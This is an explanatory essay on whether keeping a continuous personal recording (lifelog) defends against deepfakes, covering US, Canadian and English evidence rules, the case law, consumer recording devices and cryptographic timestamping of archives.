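# Whether pervasive self-recording is a sound defence against synthetic media

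## What is defensive self-recording, and what is it supposed to prevent?

Defensive self-recording is the practice of keeping a continuous record of one's own life in order to disprove false claims or fabricated recordings about oneself. It is meant to protect against synthetic media, which are images, audio or video made or altered with generative AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely shows a real person or event and passes for a genuine recording. To guard against one, a person keeps a lifelog, an archived record of their life made continuously or nearly so with wearable or phone sensors. If a video appears of a city councillor taking a bribe on Tuesday evening, the councillor can produce footage from that evening of a kitchen, a dinner and a child's homework.

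The best-known version of the idea comes from *Deep Fakes*, a California Law Review article by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019). They wrote the first draft in July 2018, when most fakes were still crude, and asked readers to imagine a worst case in which anyone can make a convincing fake cheaply, no technology exposes it quickly and no law deters it. People who cannot show where they were and what they said would then be at greater risk than people who can, and companies would start to sell alibis. Chesney and Citron predicted "a profitable new service" of "immutable life logs", which would let the victim of a deepfake produce "a certified alibi".

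Chesney and Citron thought customers would pay only a vendor with a strong reputation for keeping complete records that nobody can change, and they expected vendors to rely on blockchain for much of this. The vendor would also have to publicise the alibi quickly, which victims can seldom do alone, so they imagined standing arrangements with social media platforms. Phones already provide a weak form of the service, but a phone's location history shows only the general area the device was in, not whether its owner was there or what the owner said. Even the full service might lack sound, and so be unable to show what someone said, because some US states make it a crime to record a communication without everyone's consent.

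Chesney and Citron expected the customers to be politicians, celebrities and others whose fortunes depend on a fragile reputation. They thought few ordinary people would choose to give up so much privacy, though more than a few employers might require their staff to use the service. They urged caution rather than recommending it, partly because of the power that suppliers would gain. The reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that discusses new legal scholarship, noted that they "predict" the service without necessarily endorsing it.

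*How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2019) describes a fictional public figure, Bernie, who fears deepfakes. He records every minute of his life on a tamper-proof camera that timestamps each video and signs it with a code that only that camera's secret key can produce. When a deepfake of him appears, he finds his recording from the time of the supposed event and shows that he was doing something else. This works only if the deepfake is tied to a specific time. Boneh and colleagues concede that Bernie's proof arrives after his image has been damaged, and that the loss of privacy might hurt him more than the deepfakes would.

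Nobody would need defensive self-recording if people or software could reliably recognise a fake by examining it. Boneh and colleagues explained in 2019 that no software detector works for long, because a developer can retrain a generator against it. On 15 October 2026 OpenAI told the US judiciary that even further technical progress may not yield a scientific method of detection, according to the Taiwanese report 台灣大紀元's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026). People checking by eye also face a large volume of fakes. Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) that half of widely viewed online content is fake.

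### Two dangers, three audiences

Mitchell, a law student writing about evidence rules, warns that a party to a lawsuit may present a deepfake as real or attack a real recording as a deepfake. Both dangers also occur outside court, and a lifelog applies to each differently.

In 2018 Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared in a Teen Vogue video tearing up a shooting target. A doctored version that showed her tearing up the US Constitution went viral, and many people believed it. Chesney and Citron gave three reasons why the harm was still limited: the genuine picture was already in wide circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the fake was poor. A lifelog tries to secure the first of these advantages for anyone by making sure that a genuine record exists. It does not ensure that journalists will pay attention, and fakes are no longer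 so poor.

The González fake altered a real picture, so the original refuted it directly. A wholly invented scene has no original, so the lifelogger can only answer with their own recording from the same hour and leave the audience to infer that the two cannot both be true.

The other danger is what Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake, because people know that fakes exist. Tech Policy Press' *The ongoing fight to keep evidence intact* lists Myanmar, Gabon, India and Spain among the countries where governments or politicians have disputed damaging recordings. Self-recording is supposed to help people whose genuine recordings are denied, such as an employee whose pendant picked up a manager's threat. The argument is that the manager can dismiss a single clip, but the same clip within months of unbroken, timestamped recording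 would be harder to forge.

The liar's dividend also threatens the lifelogger's defence. Someone who answers a fake video with a video of their own is offering the kind of evidence that people have learned to doubt, and the accuser can call it fake.

Some synthetic media causes harm that an alibi cannot prevent. Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* describes an AI video of the New York federal judge who is developing policies on phony audiovisual material. It depicts the judge as a maniacal Nazi who sent an executive to prison "for being a Republican". A log of the judge's day would not counter the insult, which does not depend on where the judge was. Face-swapped pornography, the original use of the word "deepfake", can also humiliate its victim even when viewers know that it is false.

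The value of a recording also depends on who needs convincing. Courts have time, procedures and rules of evidence, and they have faced deepfake challenges less often than headlines suggest. In a survey of 931 federal judges released in March 2026 by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, only 15 had faced such a challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026) concludes from the same survey that merely objecting that evidence is a deepfake fails in most federal courtrooms. Tech Policy Press likewise found that attempts to claim the liar's dividend in court had failed. These findings are somewhat reassuring for people with genuine recordings, though 15 judges are a small sample.

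An employer deciding whether to suspend someone, or a platform deciding whether to take down a video, applies its own rules and may decide within hours. Neither has to wait for the accused to search an archive. This is why Chesney and Citron emphasize agreements between the vendor and the platforms.

The public is probably the hardest audience to reach with a recorded alibi, because nobody can make people look at it. Even a perfect alibi could miss the people who saw the fake. Chesney and Citron cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter in which users were 70 percent more likely to pass on a falsehood than accurate news. They also cite research finding that Facebook users who had consumed fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have corrected it.

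### From MyLifeBits to the AI pendant

Lifelogging is older than deepfakes, and its pioneers wanted it as an aid to memory. In 1998 Gordon Bell of Microsoft set out to digitise all his documents, which took a team of full-time assistants. In 2001 he began MyLifeBits, a system for searching the enormous collection that resulted. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored a project called LifeLog to assemble a person's transactions and movements into a timeline, but dropped it in 2004 after civil libertarians objected. Microsoft's SenseCam was a wearable camera that hung from a lanyard and took photographs automatically. The Narrative Clip and the Autographer later brought similar cameras to consumers.

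*A Privacy by Design Approach to Lifelogging*, by Gurrin, Albatal and colleagues, draws on eight years of continual lifelogging and reports that such cameras took up to 4,000 pictures a day, or roughly one every fifteen seconds of waking life, without sound. Storage and batteries explain the choice of stills. A year of images took up more than 500 gigabytes, which an ordinary hard drive could hold, and audio needed only about one gigabyte a day. A year of high-definition video needed 32 terabytes or more. Gurrin and colleagues' own trial of a wearable 4K camera implied 114 terabytes a year, at about sixteen hours a day. Bernie's scheme requires all-day video, which people did not then consider feasible.

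Gurrin and colleagues define lifelogging as producing a "permanent, private and unified multimedia record" of a person's whole experience. Early lifeloggers kept their archives for themselves, and many advised against sharing them at all. Defensive self-recording uses the same equipment but gives up privacy, one of their main assumptions, because an alibi is of no use until other people examine it.

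The recorders people can buy today are mostly pendants that listen and glasses that film. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) describes several pendants. Bee ($49.99) records everything it hears unless muted, and gives its wearer chronological transcripts and the main points of the day. Omi ($89) listens constantly and uses ChatGPT to turn conversations into summaries and to-do lists. Limitless ($99) turns meetings and calls into searchable text. Friend also listens constantly, but as a companion. *Friend's Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI's Screenless Future a Voice* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that its maker relaunched it in July 2026 with a voice, a much higher price and a subscription for memory.

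Most of these pendants give their wearers a transcript, which is useful for remembering a meeting but is weak proof, because anyone can type one. A wearer who wants an alibi would need to know whether the company also keeps the original audio, for how long, and in what form.

Many people already buy devices that record audio. *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports two million users for voice recorders made by Plaud, which projects sales of $500 million in 2026. Plaud wants its next wearable to run for eight to twelve hours on a charge, less than most people's waking day. Meta bought Limitless in 2025 and is developing an always-on audio pendant that it plans to test in 2027, according to *What Meta's Al Pendant Always-on Audio Means for Your Daily Privacy* (Horsey, 2026).

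The specifications of Meta's newest device, the Muse Charm, come closer to those of Bernie's camera. It was due to go on sale in the United States on 3 December 2026, according to 94.5 WPTI's *Meta Launches Muse Charm AI Device For $299* (2026). It has two cameras, a 5G connection and up to 24 hours of battery life, according to GadgetBond's *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion* (2026). Continuous filming would presumably drain the battery much sooner. Meta markets the device as an AI agent and notetaker that the owner summons with one press, rather than as a camera that records continuously.

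Camera glasses are the larger visual market. People seem to be buying millions of pairs a year, but it is unclear how fast that number is growing. Meta and the eyewear maker EssilorLuxottica launched a cheaper $299 line in June 2026, as PYMNTS's *Meta and Essilorluxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses* (2026) reported. For the first half of that year, Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, cites an estimate from Counterpoint Research that worldwide shipments of AI glasses rose 263 percent. Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) puts the rise at 127 percent, to 4.2 million units. The two figures can hardly measure the same thing. EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue, which also includes its Nuance Audio products, grew by 20 percent, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds*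 (2026).

Owning a pair of recording glasses does not make someone a lifelogger. The wearer has to start each recording, and a light on the frame is meant to warn others. An archive built this way leaves most of the wearer's time unrecorded, whereas Bernie's defence calls for a record with few gaps.

A person who keeps a lifelog for protection relies on four claims. The first is that others can trust the archive, even though the person wearing the camera often has the strongest motive to edit it. The second is that the archive will cover the disputed moment, which the accuser chooses. The third is that the audience will believe what it sees. As an illustration, if each of these three held four times in five, independently of the others, the alibi would succeed about half the time. The fourth claim is that the burden of recording is bearable, and that burden falls on the recorder and everyone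 within range every day, whether or not a deepfake ever appears.

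## What must a court see before it accepts a recording as genuine?

Courts have a more explicit test for recordings than most employers or platforms do. Before a jury sees a video, the party offering it, called the proponent, must authenticate it by showing that it is what the proponent says it is. The party resisting it is called the opponent. The test in US federal courts, set out in Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, is easy to pass, and many states have modelled their own rules on it.

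Rule 901(a) requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, describes two standards of proof that judges apply when deciding whether to admit evidence. For most disputes about authenticity, Rule 104(b) requires the judge to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, and if so to let the jury decide. For matters such as the reliability of expert testimony, Rule 104(a) requires the judge to be personally persuaded that the requirement for admission is more likely than not met.

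The difference matters when a recording is doubtful. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a video is genuine, but that a sensible juror could put it at 60. The jury would see the video under the lower standard but not under the higher one. Much of the American debate about deepfakes in court is about when to move from the lower standard to the higher.

### How a lifelog gets in

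Rule 901(b) lists examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate a recording, and a lifelogger could use several of them. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge. The councillor who answers a bribery video with footage of a Tuesday evening at home could testify to wearing the camera that evening and say that the footage matches what happened. The councillor could also point to distinctive characteristics, such as the kitchen, the child's homework, or a television showing a football match played that night. Under Rule 901(b)(9), someone could instead describe the process that made the recording and show that it produces accurate results. Lawyers use this method for security cameras that nobody was watching, and it suits a device that films and timestamps automatically.

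The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing the process route to authentication, Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal in light of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Courts still rely on the rule. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe *United States v. Martinez*, in which a defendant in California said that AI had fabricated or altered wiretap recordings and asked to inspect the original equipment. The judge refused because Rule 901(b)(9) gave the government a way to authenticate the recordings and the defendant could still argue fabrication to the jury.

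The evidence a proponent needs depends on what they claim the recording shows. The councillor claims that the video shows a particular kitchen at seven o'clock on a particular Tuesday. A neighbour may recognise the room, but the date has to come from the councillor's memory, something in the picture that fixes the evening, or the device's clock. A lifelog therefore depends more on its timestamps than most home video does, and an opponent attacking the alibi would sensibly start with them.

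Two provisions in force since December 2017 can spare the proponent the cost of bringing a technician to court. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produced a record and that the system gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, confirms the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Two matching hashes are therefore good evidence that a copy is exact, but they don't show that the file was genuine when its hash was first computed.

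An employee of a lifelogging company could presumably sign such certificates for any customer who needed an alibi, but the opponent is entitled to notice and a chance to contest them. Certification under Rule 902(13) also "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable", according to the committee's note to the rule, which Furman quotes.

Under Rule 1003, a duplicate is admissible to the same extent as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or it would be unfair to admit the copy. A lifelogger whose camera uploads footage to a company's servers and then overwrites its own memory can therefore usually use the uploaded copy in place of the original.

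The transcripts and summaries that AI pendants produce are a harder case. A witness could easily show that the pendant's software generated a summary, but that would not show the summary was accurate. The committee has drafted a separate Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The rule would apply where the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony, and the revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. It is unclear whether the rule would cover a plain transcript, but it seems more likely to cover a summary that infers who agreed to what. Either way, the original audio would be a simpler exhibit to defend, if the wearer kept it.

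### What happens when the opponent cries deepfake

Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, collected the recent cases in an April 2026 memorandum for the committee. Two state courts reached opposite results within weeks of each other.

In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the admission of a video that showed the defendant committing sexual abuse. The prosecution had authenticated it with circumstantial evidence. Amyda argued before and throughout the trial that the video might be a deepfake, but he pointed to nothing in the record to support this, and the court saw nothing artificial in the video. The court held that "bare conjecture is not enough" to raise a genuine question about the original under the test for duplicates. It treated possible fakery as a question of how much weight the video deserved, and Amyda was free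 to tell the jury that the video was fake.

In *Matter of M.S.*, decided on 17 February 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The majority pointed to the technical skill of a party who had held the videos. It also gave little weight to the rooms and furniture matching the real home, because people who make fakes usually start from genuine pictures of real places. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the majority had relied on "sheer surmise" and would now require an expert whenever a litigant alleged a deepfake. Judge Troutman asked how anyone could authenticate a video if circumstantial evidence no longer counted.

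The majority was surely right that a match between the room in a video and the real room proves less than it used to. The dissenters worried that if suspicion alone can exclude a video, its proponent must pay for an expert even when the opponent has no evidence that it is fake. Other courts have been less demanding. Maryland's highest court held in *Mooney v. State* (2024), a decision that discussed deepfakes, that a proponent need not rule out every possibility inconsistent with authenticity.

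*Matter of M.S.* makes it harder for lifeloggers in New York to get their recordings accepted, because much the same facts that troubled the majority tend to apply to them. A person who keeps a continuous archive is likely to be comfortable with technology, has usually had custody of the recordings, and will point to familiar surroundings as proof that the recordings are real. The decision is a strong practical reason to leave the archive with someone else, or at least to keep a record that an outside expert can check.

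The ordinary rules can also admit recordings too easily. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia over a settlement agreement, the defendant said that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Capra objects that a good voice clone will fool this kind of witness.

A California court caught a fake in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute. The plaintiffs submitted video testimony from a woman who spoke in a monotone and whose mouth did not match her words. The court had a genuine video of the same woman and found that the accent, cadence and gestures were quite different. The file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, listed the camera as an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required features that came only with the iPhone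 15. The judge dismissed the whole case as a sanction.

This is a limited success. Capra calls the video one of the worst deepfakes ever, and the judge remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other exhibits but lacked both the money and the expertise to investigate them. The case does suggest that a lifelog could be useful for comparison as well as for an alibi. The court had a genuine video to compare with the fake, and a lifelogger would have thousands of hours of such material. But comparison will help less as fakes improve, and leaked recordings would give a forger plenty of source material.

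Judges can also restrain lawyers who try to spread doubt without evidence. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court agreed that the defence could not demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because it had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". These decisions help anyone with a genuine recording, but judges do not apply the principle evenly. Amyda made an unsupported claim of fakery at trial, and the judge in *Martinez* left the defendant free to make one.

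### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has been studying deepfakes since 2023. In November 2024 it considered a draft covering "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts. The current draft of Rule 901(c) is narrower and deals only with fabrication by generative AI. It has two steps:

1. The opponent must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. If the opponent cannot, the ordinary rules apply and the judge inquires no further.
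2. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

The second step would change the result in a case like *Burnley* if the defendant had real evidence of fakery. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness who recognises a voice or a face will not ordinarily be enough at that stage. A certificate would not exempt an archive from this step, since the draft also covers items authenticated under Rule 902. The opponent would have to give reasonable notice of the challenge, normally before trial. An opponent who lost before the judge could still present evidence of fakery to the jury.

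It is unclear how demanding the first step is. In the committee minutes attached to Furman's report, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how an opponent could ever make the required showing if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there could be other signs, such as the device an item came from or whether it sits among genuine items. Furman thought a defendant might meet the requirement quite easily, perhaps with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find that statement sufficient, and that a bare claim would not be enough.

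The value of defensive self-recording in court depends a good deal on what judges require from a person who says a recording is fake. If a sworn denial is enough to pass the first step, nobody needs years of footage to get that far. If judges want more than the accused person's word, a lifelog could be one of the few things an ordinary person can offer against a flawless fake.

Capra's main argument for the rule is that a serious challenge currently has too little effect. Even if an opponent has good evidence of fakery, the proponent can still get the item to the jury by meeting the same low standard as before. He thinks judges will become better than jurors at resolving these disputes because judges will see many of them and a juror will see one. Furman added that AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and, when they are video or sound, unusually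 hard for a jury to disregard.

Committee members who opposed the rule replied that judges have long handled forgery and that submitting fake evidence is already a crime. Shapiro predicted that a special rule would encourage claims of fakery and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also doubted that judges would detect fakes any better than jurors if the fakes are as good as people say.

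In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, which had a 45 percent response rate, only 15 of 931 judges had faced a deepfake challenge, and ten of those 15 had faced just one in the previous two years. Of the judges who had never faced one, 82 percent said they would require the challenger to make some initial showing before they looked further. Judges with experience were less strict. Eight had required a showing and nine had not, counting two judges who were unsure whether they had faced a challenge. Only five of the 15 wanted a new rule, compared with 55 percent of the judges who had never faced a challenge.

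The survey of seventeen judges is too small to support much of a conclusion. It also counted only challenges, so it would miss a fake that nobody questioned. One respondent did mention a Texas informant whose false recordings led to the indictment of an innocent person, without any ruling on their authenticity. Judge Erica Yew of California, quoted in Capra's memorandum, thinks fake evidence is much more common than public reports suggest.

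In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now. It planned to refine the text, keep it ready, and hear from technologists and litigators at its autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists for 15 October in Boston. The event was to consider whether the two AI drafts were necessary at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers. OpenAI also warned the judiciary in May that deepfakes could challenge the courts, and IBTimes UK reports that Meta said the same.

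The warnings do not seem to have sped up the rulemaking. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, because of the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee's parent body, which must approve any draft before the public can comment on it, next meets on 5 January 2027. If the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. Another year's delay would move that date to December 2029, so anyone who starts a lifelog today should plan for the existing rules.

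### Canada and England

In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidance to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools, deepfakes and digital evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Ontario is going further by drafting rules. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November.

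The Canada Evidence Act starts from nearly the same low threshold as Rule 901. The proponent of an electronic document needs evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that the document is what it purports to be. The Act also addresses the integrity of the system that stored the document. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, a court presumes that the system was sound if the opponent kept the record, or if an outsider who was not under the proponent's control kept it in the ordinary course of business. Someone who stores their own lifelog gets neither presumption and must instead show that the equipment was working properly. A commercial storage company might qualify as an outsider, though the opponent could argue that a company storing whatever a customer's camera uploads is acting under that customer's control.

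Under Rule 32.19 of the English Civil Procedure Rules, a party is taken to accept the authenticity of a document that the other side discloses, which can include a video, unless they serve notice in time that they want the other side to prove it at trial. They need no evidence of fakery to serve that notice, whereas draft Rule 901(c) would require more of an American opponent. The English rule can probably be less demanding because a judge sitting alone decides most civil cases, so there is usually no jury to protect from a doubtful recording.

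### The archive as exhibit and as weapon

A lifelog can enter an American court case in two ways. The first is as an exhibit offered by the person who recorded it, as with the councillor's kitchen footage. In most places it should be easy to have the judge admit it, because the threshold is low and the jury is supposed to decide afterwards whether the footage is genuine. The opponent will tell the jury that the person with the most to gain from the footage also controlled the archive it came from.

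A guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advises judges who suspect a deepfake to ask where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else corroborates it. The first three questions are about the chain of custody, the documented history of who held an item of evidence and what they did to it. A continuous archive has no special advantage on these, but it may do better on corroboration, because witnesses and outside records can confirm the recordings from the hours before and after the disputed one. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article Capra's memorandum reproduces, makes a similar point about phones. In a serious dispute, he trusts an examination of the source device, where a photo sits among thousands of others with consistent timestamps and logs, far more than an examination of the file alone.

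The recorder can also use the archive to keep the other side's video out. Draft Rule 901(c) would require evidence of fabrication, but its text does not require that evidence to come from the video itself. In the survey, the Federal Judicial Center asked judges who would require an initial showing what they would want to see. Of the 679 who answered, 89 mentioned a direct attack on the item, such as a visible flaw in the video. Another 53 mentioned an indirect attack, such as evidence that the video shows someone in a place they have never been. One of the judges who had faced a challenge had required an indirect showing, and the Center's researchers give "an alibi that disproved the deepfake" as their example.

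Fifty-three is only 8 percent of the comments, but most judges described how much evidence they would want, not what kind, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would accept an alibi. Few would expect much evidence. The most common answer, from 42 percent, was some minimal evidence such as an affidavit or a technical finding, and 35 percent wanted only a reasoned argument. Just 3 percent would insist on an expert. A timestamped recording of the challenger at home during the supposed event should satisfy most of them.

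An alibi does not prove that a video was made with generative AI. If the councillor was at home on Tuesday, a video of the councillor taking a bribe that day must be wrong, but it could be genuine footage of another day or of someone who looks similar. The first step of the draft rule concerns fabrication by generative AI, so a strict judge might ask for more than an alibi. The councillor could still rely on ordinary Rule 901, which requires a proponent who says that a video shows Tuesday to offer some evidence that it does.

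The tactic also exposes the archive to the same attack. If the two recordings cannot both be genuine, each is evidence against the other, so the accuser can cite the bribery video as a reason to think the kitchen footage is fake. Under the present rules, both recordings would probably go to the jury. Under the draft, both sides might pass the first step, and each would then have to persuade the judge that its own recording was more likely than not authentic. At most one side can succeed, because the probabilities of two incompatible claims cannot add up to more than one. Quite possibly neither would, for example if the judge thought each recording had a 45 percent chance of being genuine. That result might satisfy the councillor, because the accusation would lose its video, and it might also satisfy an accuser who had other witnesses.

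All this assumes the court hears both sides before it acts, but courts can grant urgent restraining orders after hearing only from the person who asks. In an NBC News interview reproduced in Capra's memorandum, Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana said his wife could cheaply clone his voice into a threatening message and take it to a courthouse, where a judge would sign a restraining order "every single time". A lifelog might help Schlegel get the order lifted at a later hearing, but by then he could have had to leave his home.

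The law professor Edward Cheng argues that no new rule is necessary, because people will come to trust recordings based on who vouches for them. Yew worries that the burden of proof will shift without anyone deciding that it should. A defendant may in practice have to prove that a video is fake and that they were not doing what it shows. Self-recording is an attempt to prepare for that burden, and it would be most useful in a legal system that had already become less fair to people without recordings.

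### The recorder's own words

Even if a court accepts a recording as genuine, it can still exclude statements in it as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the present trial that a party offers to prove that what was said is true. Federal courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine a past remark. The rule also covers a party's own earlier statements when that party offers them, so someone accused of bribery cannot prove their innocence by playing a recording of themselves telling a friend, "I never took a penny."

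Much of a lifelog is not hearsay, because a picture of a kitchen, or of someone silently washing up, is not a statement. The councillor's voice in the kitchen is evidence that the councillor was there, whatever the words were. Timestamps are not hearsay either, because a machine produces them. Furman's report argues that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output for a similar reason, since nobody can cross-examine an AI.

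The hearsay rule also doesn't block the most important use of recorded speech, which is to show what someone said. Suppose a fake audio clip has the councillor asking a developer for money, and the councillor's pendant recorded the real conversation. The recording isn't hearsay if the councillor offers it to prove what the two of them said, not that it was true. But a recorded statement such as "It's Tuesday, it's seven o'clock and I'm at home" is hearsay if the person who made the recording offers it to prove the day, the time or the place.

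Some exceptions may help. One covers a description of an event made while the speaker was perceiving it or immediately afterwards, which might make the remark about Tuesday admissible. Another admits a witness's earlier consistent statement to answer a charge that the witness recently made the story up. The Supreme Court held in *Tome v. United States* (1995) that, for this purpose, the witness must have made the statement before the motive to lie arose. An opponent can use this rule against someone who records their life in order to have a defence, by arguing that they were speaking for a future jury all along.

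The hearsay rule also restricts the two sides unequally. It does not stop a party from using an opponent's own statements against them, so an accuser could play the councillor's careless remarks from the archive, while the councillor could not freely play the denials. Rule 106 offers a partial remedy: if one side plays part of a recording, the other can require any further part that in fairness the jury should hear with it, and since December 2023 this has applied even if that part is hearsay. England largely avoids the problem in civil cases, where the Civil Evidence Act 1995 ended the exclusion of hearsay.

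Hearsay matters less when a lifelogger is asking a judge to exclude a video than when the lifelogger is trying to persuade a jury. Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible may consider material that the jury could not hear, unless it is privileged. The judge could therefore consider the councillor's remark about Tuesday when deciding whether to exclude the bribery video, even if no hearsay exception would let the jury hear it.

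## How can a personal archive show that it has not been altered?

Anyone deciding whether to believe the councillor's kitchen footage or the bribery video will want to know whether the councillor edited the footage. With a suitable camera and a few kilobytes of extra data, the councillor can show a stranger that a recording has not changed since a known time. The technique is inexpensive and well understood, but it does not establish an alibi by itself.

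### One short number for a whole day

Suppose the councillor's camera records from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. and saves the video in five-minute segments, 192 in all. Protecting them takes four steps.

1. The camera signs each segment. A chip in the camera contains a private key, a secret number that the chip uses but never releases. The chip computes a digital signature from the key and the segment, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If it checks out, this private key signed exactly this file. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the public key, so a stranger can tell the key of a genuine camera from one that somebody made up at home.
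2. The software computes a hash of each signed segment. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same result.
3. The software combines the 192 hashes into a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 96, then repeats this to get 48, 24, 12, 6 and 3. A filler value makes the three up to four, and two more rounds leave a single hash at the top.
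4. The software sends the top hash to an outsider. This can be a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result, or a public log that many people copy and nobody can quietly rewrite, such as a blockchain.

At 4 megabits per second, the day's video takes up about 29 gigabytes, but the top hash is only 32 bytes. The outsider receives only the hash and cannot reconstruct the video from it. A year of top hashes takes up less than 12 kilobytes, so the councillor can commit to a year of footage without showing anyone any of it. Boneh and colleagues describe a similar proposal, a product called Amber Authenticate, in which cameras would regularly post signatures of their video to a blockchain.

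Months later, the councillor needs the segment from 7:00 to 7:05 on Tuesday evening and gives an examiner that segment, which is about 150 megabytes, and eight hashes totalling 256 bytes. The examiner sees none of the day's other footage. The first hash is that of the next segment, from 7:05 to 7:10. Each of the others covers a block of segments twice as large as the one before, and one of them is the filler. The examiner hashes the disputed segment, joins the result to the first of the eight hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats the step with each remaining hash. After eight rounds, the examiner has a top hash to compare with the one that the councillor lodged on Tuesday. If anyone has changed even a single pixel, the two will not match.

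A hash hides a video because nobody can guess the video's exact bytes. A short transcript is easier to guess, so someone could hash likely versions until one matched. Adding a secret random number to each item before hashing it prevents this.

### What a match proves

When the hashes match, the examiner knows that these exact bytes existed by the time on the stamp and were signed with this key. This assumes that nobody has broken the hash function, nobody has stolen or misused the key, and the timestamping service is honest. The last assumption matters less with a public log, because many people hold copies of it.

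How much the timestamp helps depends on what the accuser alleges. Suppose the councillor lodges Tuesday's top hash at midnight and the bribery video appears on Friday. An accuser who says the councillor faked the kitchen footage in response to the video must be wrong, because the footage already existed. But a councillor who took a bribe at seven o'clock on Tuesday evening would have known at once that an alibi might be useful, and would have had five hours to fake one before the hash was lodged. Lodging a hash for every segment as the camera finishes it would leave far less time for this and need only about 6 kilobytes a day.

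The stamp also shows only the latest time at which the footage could have been recorded. The councillor could film a quiet evening in March and lodge the footage in June as if it were new. The camera's clock is a weak safeguard if its owner can change it. The recording has to include something that nobody could have known earlier to rule out old footage. The football match on the councillor's television does this informally.

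In September 2026, Apple launched Reference Image, a photo mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that helps show when a picture was taken (Apple, 2026). The phone collects a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average. When the owner takes a picture, the phone binds the latest token to it and then requests another, so the owner must have taken the picture between the two times. Apple argues that earlier systems fell short because they relied on the device's operating system for the time.

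A lifelogging camera could do the same with every segment. Anyone forging an evening's footage would then have to fabricate each segment after one token arrived and get the camera to sign it before the next stamp.

### Missing footage, borrowed cameras and staged scenes

Unaltered footage can still be incomplete. *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021) describes a video system for viewers who, like anyone judging a lifelog, do not trust the person operating the camera. The signed data include each segment's number, the total number of segments and the total number of frames, so a viewer can tell if any segments or frames have been dropped. The same numbering in the councillor's archive would expose a deleted segment, but not what happened while the camera was off or why it was off.

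A person could also keep two archives, and numbering the entries doesn't reveal this. They could run two cameras, or submit hashes to the log for two versions of the same evening, and later produce whichever was more convenient. If the log ties every entry to a registered device, an examiner can at least see that there are two entries and ask for both.

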